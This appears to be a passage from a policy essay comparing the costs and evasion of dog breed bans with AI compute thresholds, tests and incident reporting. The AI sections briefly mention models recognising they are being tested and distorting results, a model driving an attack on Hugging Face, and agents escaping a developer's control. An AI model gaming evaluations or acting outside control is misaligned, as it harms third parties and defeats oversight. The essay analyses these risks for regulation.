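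Greater Manchester Police reduced its kennel costs while seizing more dogs. College of Policing's *Dog kennelling demand reduction programme* (2026) reports that the force had about 220 dogs in kennels at the peak, costing over £1 million a year. It set up a specialist court for dog cases and began returning low-risk banned dogs to their owners before trial, under strict conditions. The number in kennels fell to 59, although seizures rose from 50 to 76 a month.

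The number of dogs in kennels is roughly the number seized each month multiplied by the average stay in months. On the Manchester figures, the average stay fell from about 4.4 months to about three and a half weeks. At the earlier average, 76 seizures a month would have filled more than 330 kennels. The College of Policing lists the scheme as untested, and dogs that go straight home count as stays of zero, which lowers the average. Still, the figures suggest that slow courts caused much of the expense, and they show that assessing individual dogs can make a category rule cheaper to enforce.

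Police chiefs also want to settle minor cases without a trial and save prosecutions for people who deliberately breed and sell banned dogs. At present, an owner with an unregistered XL Bully has to go to court, even if they did not know what type of dog they had bought.

### The end of compulsory insurance

Owners of exempt dogs used to need insurance against injuries to other people. By 2026 the only provider was Dogs Trust, a charity that opposes breed bans and offered the cover through its membership scheme. The charity told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the cost had doubled each year and that it could no longer carry "the financial burden of this legislation" (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from the Dogs Trust regarding changes to the Companion Club*, 2026). It had asked the government for money or an alternative but received neither.

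Dogs Trust withdrew its insurance cover on 1 July 2026, and ministers dropped the insurance requirement the same day because no other suitable product existed, according to the UK government's *New safety measures introduced to protect children around banned dog breeds* (2026). If ministers had kept the requirement, tens of thousands of owners would have been breaking the law through no fault of their own.

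Owners are still liable for any harm, but Insurance Times says there may be a "protection gap" that leaves victims exposed. Insurance was one of the scheme's better-justified conditions, because many owners could not pay for a severe injury themselves, and the scheme has now lost it. Lawmakers who want AI developers to insure against disasters should first check that insurers will sell the cover.

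Ministers added another condition at the same time. Since 1 November 2026, owners must not leave a child under 12 near a banned dog at home without an adult present. Unlike the muzzle rule, this condition applies in private, and it will be hard to enforce because police will seldom know who was in the room unless a child gets hurt.

### Prince George's County

Prince George's County, Maryland, banned pit bulls in 1997 and set up a task force in 2002 to review its laws on vicious animals. According to an article in the City of Everett, Washington's *2012/07/25 Council Agenda Packet* (2012), the task force reported in 2003 that the county's animal service had spent about $560,000 over two years on keeping pit bulls. The task force called the ban inefficient and hard to enforce, and recommended repealing it.

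That is $280,000 a year, consistent with the "more than $250,000" in ASPCA's *Are Breed-Specific Laws Effective?*. Both the article and the ASPCA, an American animal charity, oppose breed laws. According to the article, the county impounded more than 900 pit bulls a year and eventually put down most of those it held through the hearings. The cost per dog was about $310, much less than in Britain.

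The county kept the ban for another two decades. Its council voted in November 2025 to repeal it, and the repeal took effect in February 2026. Prince George's County's *New Pit Bull Terrier Bill* puts the cost of enforcement at $3 million a year, more than ten times the task force's figure. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference. The older figure covered only keeping the dogs, so the newer one probably includes staff and other costs.

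Even at that price, the ban did not get rid of pit bulls. The council's chair, Ed Burroughs, said the county had 20,000 to 25,000 of them (WTOP's *Pit bulls could soon be out of the dog house* (2025)), while The Independent's *Ban on dog breed lifted after nearly 30 years* gives an estimate of 30,000. At 900 a year, officers would have needed more than 20 years to impound them all, even if no puppies were born. County officials admitted they had too few officers to enforce the ban everywhere, according to Fox 5 DC's *New bill would lift pit bull ban in Prince George's County*.

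The new law raises fines for dangerous dogs of any breed to $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third. It also requires every dog to be on a lead. Anyone who adopts a dog of a formerly banned breed still needs a $25 permit and compulsory training. The county has replaced a ban with conduct rules, general duties and a much lighter category rule.

### Did owners switch to other breeds?

Opponents of breed bans have long predicted that people who want an intimidating dog will buy a different one. The ASPCA attributes this prediction to the US Centers for Disease Control. In ITV News' *Cane Corso* (2025), Samantha Gaines of the RSPCA called a shift to another large, powerful breed "inevitable" after the XL Bully ban. The Cane Corso is an Italian guard dog that can weigh 50 kg, and some Scots fear it will be the next status dog, according to STV News' *Has ban on XL Bully dogs made Scots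 safer?*.

The data so far measure only interest in other breeds. In June 2024, a few months after the XL Bully ban, an online platform reported increases in people looking to buy Presa Canarios (13.3%), Cane Corsos (9.2%) and Staffordshire bull terriers (8%), according to Vet Times (2024). In 2025 the Cane Corso was the most searched-for breed in the UK, according to Countryfile's *Could this powerful Italian guard dog be the next banned breed*. People also search for a breed after reading about an attack, so neither figure shows that former XL Bully owners bought these breeds. The Kennel Club does not register Cane Corsos, so its puppy figures cannot settle the question.

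Research on earlier bans has the same gap. Nilson and colleagues had no figures on dog ownership in Denmark, so their study cannot show whether Danes replaced the 13 banned breeds with similar dogs.

Berlin offers indirect evidence that owners of restricted breeds did not all switch to unlisted dogs that were just as dangerous. The city restricted a list of breeds in about 2000. Between 1999 and 2011, recorded incidents involving the listed breeds fell from 531 to 78, according to the Berlin Senate's *Hundebisse in Berlin*. If all the owners had switched, incidents involving unlisted dogs should have risen by around 450, but they fell from 2,229 to 1,164. Other changes, such as tighter rules for all dogs or less reporting, could have hidden some switching, but they would have had to be large to hide a complete switch.

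Owners can also move a dog to a place with weaker rules, or sell it there. The number of licensed XL Bullies in Northern Ireland doubled, to about 200, in the six months after ministers announced the ban in England and Wales (The Irish News' *Licensed XL Bully dog numbers double in the north*). Some of these dogs may have come from England, while others may already have lived in Northern Ireland with owners who licensed them because they expected restrictions there too.

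### What conduct rules cost

A fair comparison needs the cost of enforcing conduct rules alone, but police accounts tend to combine it with the cost of enforcing breed rules. The Manchester figures, for example, cover all dogs seized under dangerous-dog law. A dog that has bitten someone also has to be housed until its case ends.

Conduct rules are unlikely to be cheap to enforce in Britain. Police in England and Wales recorded 32,568 offences of a dog injuring someone in 2024, several times the number of suspected banned dogs they seized. If each offence took one officer a single working day, the total would be about a year's work for 150 officers. Conduct cases can also be harder to prove, because officers need witnesses to the dog's behaviour.

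A ban, however, adds to the cost of conduct rules, because a government that bans a breed still investigates bites by other dogs. The Prince George's task force found that another part of the county's code already covered every offence an owner or animal could commit under the ban. In 2001 neighbouring Anne Arundel County estimated that it would need two more animal control officers and two more vans to enforce a proposed statewide pit bull ban, at a first-year cost of $116,200, according to the Maryland General Assembly. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether it prevents enough first attacks to justify the extra money.

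Rules that apply to every dog also have compliance problems. In September 2022 Berlin's tax office had records of 128,852 dogs, but owners had entered only 46,674 in the city's compulsory register, according to the Berlin Senate. By December 2023 the register had grown to 58,943, so some owners were probably late. It then listed only 277 dogs as dangerous because of their breed (Berlin Senate), although three districts later reported 617 dogs of listed breeds (Berlin Senate). The owners had not hidden these dogs from the districts, but the information had not reached the central register.

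### Ways around a compute threshold

Some developers may try to keep their training compute just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies will have a reason to do this, especially while there are several defensible ways to count compute, but they give no example of a company that has. A developer might argue, for instance, that the work lost in a failed training run should not count. If that work came to 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the rest to 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk only if the lost work counted.

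A developer whose model is close to a compute threshold loses little by staying below it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, using 10% less compute sets the developer back by only about five weeks. But training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the EU threshold, so its developer could not have stayed below the threshold without building a far weaker model. This kind of avoidance is therefore mainly a problem with mid-sized models.

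Regulators could look for developers who keep models just under the EU's compute threshold to avoid regulation. Economists detect tax avoidance in a similar way, by checking whether an unusual number of cases fall just below a cutoff. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would fall in such a cluster, but a single model isn't enough to establish intent. Too few developers publish precise figures for outsiders to run the check, and the EU requires notification only above the threshold. A duty to report compute from, say, half the threshold would give regulators the missing data.

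Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators who suspect such tricks will start auditing training runs, which would be expensive for both sides and would not improve safety. But a basic check against a chip-rental company's records need not be very intrusive. Checking would be harder if the developer owned its chips.

Adding a second condition to a rule can create another way to avoid it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Legislators added a condition that the compute cost at least $100 million, to keep the bill from covering ordinary models as computing got cheaper. A developer with cheap chips or favourable accounting might then have exceeded the compute threshold but stayed below the cost threshold.

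Building on someone else's model is common, but nobody appears to have shown that a company did it to escape a threshold. The EU's one-third rule covers large modifications, but two companies could each add 30% to a model's training in turn without either reaching one-third, even though the final version would have had 69% more training than the original. Regulators could close this gap by counting all the training since the last version that somebody took responsibility for.

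Training a small model on a larger one's answers is also well documented, as with DeepSeek's small R1 models. Developers probably do this because small models are cheaper to run. Counting the compute used to generate the answers adds little to the total, so testing the small model directly or extending a large developer's duties to everything it trains would work better.

Companies are also known to keep models internal, as OpenAI did with the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to have done so because the model was for research. But if the rules for public models grew stricter, companies could start keeping models internal to take advantage of a possible gap in EU law. California's requirement to report on internal use partly addresses this problem.

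A developer might also release a model only where the rules are weaker, though none seems to have done so yet in response to compute thresholds. Training the model abroad would not avoid the EU's rules, which apply to any model on the European market. The developer would have to give up European customers, which is a lot to lose to avoid some tests and reports, though it might be worthwhile to avoid a ban. The different thresholds in Europe and the American states are a milder version of the problem.

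### Ways around tests and incident reports

A company can avoid an evaluation trigger by not testing for the relevant ability, by testing half-heartedly or by showing the regulator only some of the results. The first two are mostly fears, because skipped tests leave no evidence. The third has a documented parallel in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. Models can also distort results by recognising that they are being tested. Making specific tests compulsory and giving outsiders the right to repeat them would reduce all of these problems.

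Disputes over definitions are well documented, including those over Anthropic's thresholds for biology and for speeding up AI research. Observers also disagree about compute rules, such as whether OpenAI's o1 would have met SB 1047's definition. Lawmakers can settle a dispute over compute by specifying what to count, but counting can't settle whether a model gives a terrorist "significant" help.

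Under-reporting of incidents is harder to prove, because the law may not have required a report. Most of the cases in which OpenAI lost control of agents never became public, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident probably didn't cover them. Dog-bite records are similarly incomplete because some families don't report bites.

Penalties may be too small to change a large company's behaviour. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught if it breaks its own safety framework. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is then an expected cost of $100,000, which the company earns in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover gives an expected cost of $15 million, or about a day's revenue. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is a much stronger threat, and damage to the company's reputation may be too.

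### The price of complying and the regulators' workload

One of Anthropic's biology exercises gives some idea of what a serious evaluation costs. It gave 32 people 16 hours each to work with Claude Mythos 5.2, for a total of up to 512 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, their time would cost up to about $100,000, not counting graders, staff and computing. A laboratory trial would cost much more per person and need hundreds of participants.

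Ten exercises of that size would cost about $1 million. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips to train a model at the EU threshold costs about $7 million, so the tests would add about 15%. At the American threshold, where training costs about $70 million, they would add 1.5%. Testing costs do not fall with model size, so a low threshold is hardest on smaller developers.

Regulators will need enough qualified people to read the results. Forecasts suggest that about 20 to 80 new models a year will pass the EU threshold up to 2028. If reviewing each one took a specialist three months, the AI Office would need five to 20 specialists for this work alone. That is far fewer than the 220 dog officers British police had after the ban, but people who can assess a frontier model are much scarcer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments have little of this expertise and that a threshold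 covering too many models would divert it from the most serious risks.

Investigating incidents takes more people at short notice. METR's three-person team covered only part of the Hugging Face case. Neither California's Office of Emergency Services nor New York's new office has to review each model before release, so their workload will depend mainly on how many incidents companies report and how closely officials investigate them.

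### Who pays

Under a breed ban, owners of harmless dogs pay for muzzles and neutering, and taxpayers pay to house the dogs that police seize. For a time, a charity that opposed the ban also paid for insurance. Conduct rules put more of the cost on the owners of dogs that have caused trouble. Multnomah County, for instance, charges them for the dog's microchip and photograph. But by then the first victim has already been injured.

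A compute threshold makes every large developer pay for tests and reports, even those whose models turn out to be harmless. Large developers can afford this more easily than most dog owners can afford a court case, and they can pass some of the cost on to customers. A rule that applies only after an incident spares careful developers most of this expense, but the first costs may fall on a third party such as Hugging Face, which had no part in the test that harmed it.

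Police must also pay to feed and house a seized dog until a court decides its fate. Storing a suspended AI model costs almost nothing, although the developer loses revenue during the suspension. Temporary restrictions should therefore be cheaper for an AI regulator than for the police, and the regulator has less reason to rush the final decision.

| Field | Way of escaping the rule | Evidence | Possible countermeasure |
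|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Keeping a banned dog without a certificate | Documented; police seized 4,586 suspected dogs in eight months, but the total is unknown | A long registration period, and lighter penalties for owners who come forward |
| Dogs | Registering, then ignoring the conditions | Suspected; Defra accepted neutering forms for about 56% of dogs due by the last two deadlines | Confirmation directly from vets, and spot checks |
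| Dogs | Buying an unlisted breed | Mostly predicted; online interest rose, but there are no ownership figures | Rules based on size or conduct |
| Dogs | Moving a dog to another jurisdiction | Possible; licences doubled in Northern Ireland for unknown reasons | The same starting date everywhere |
| Dogs | Not reporting a bite | Documented, especially within families | A duty to record serious bites |
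| AI | Training just below the threshold | Feared | Reporting of compute from a lower level, and one method of counting |
| AI | Modifying an existing model | Common practice, but not shown to be evasion | Adding up successive modifications |
| AI | Training on a larger model's answers | Common practice, but not shown to be evasion | Tests of small models, and duties that cover all of a large developer's models |
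| AI | Using a model only internally | Documented, apparently for research | Duties that begin before release |
| AI | Releasing a model elsewhere | Feared | Similar rules in the main markets |
| AI | Testing selectively | Mostly feared; OpenAI limited what METR could examine | Compulsory tests that outsiders can repeat |
| AI | Disputing or changing a definition | Documented | Thresholds set by a regulator, with reasons published for each decision |
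| AI | Not reporting an incident | Suspected; many cases never became public, but the law may not have required reports | A broader definition that includes near misses, and access to company records |
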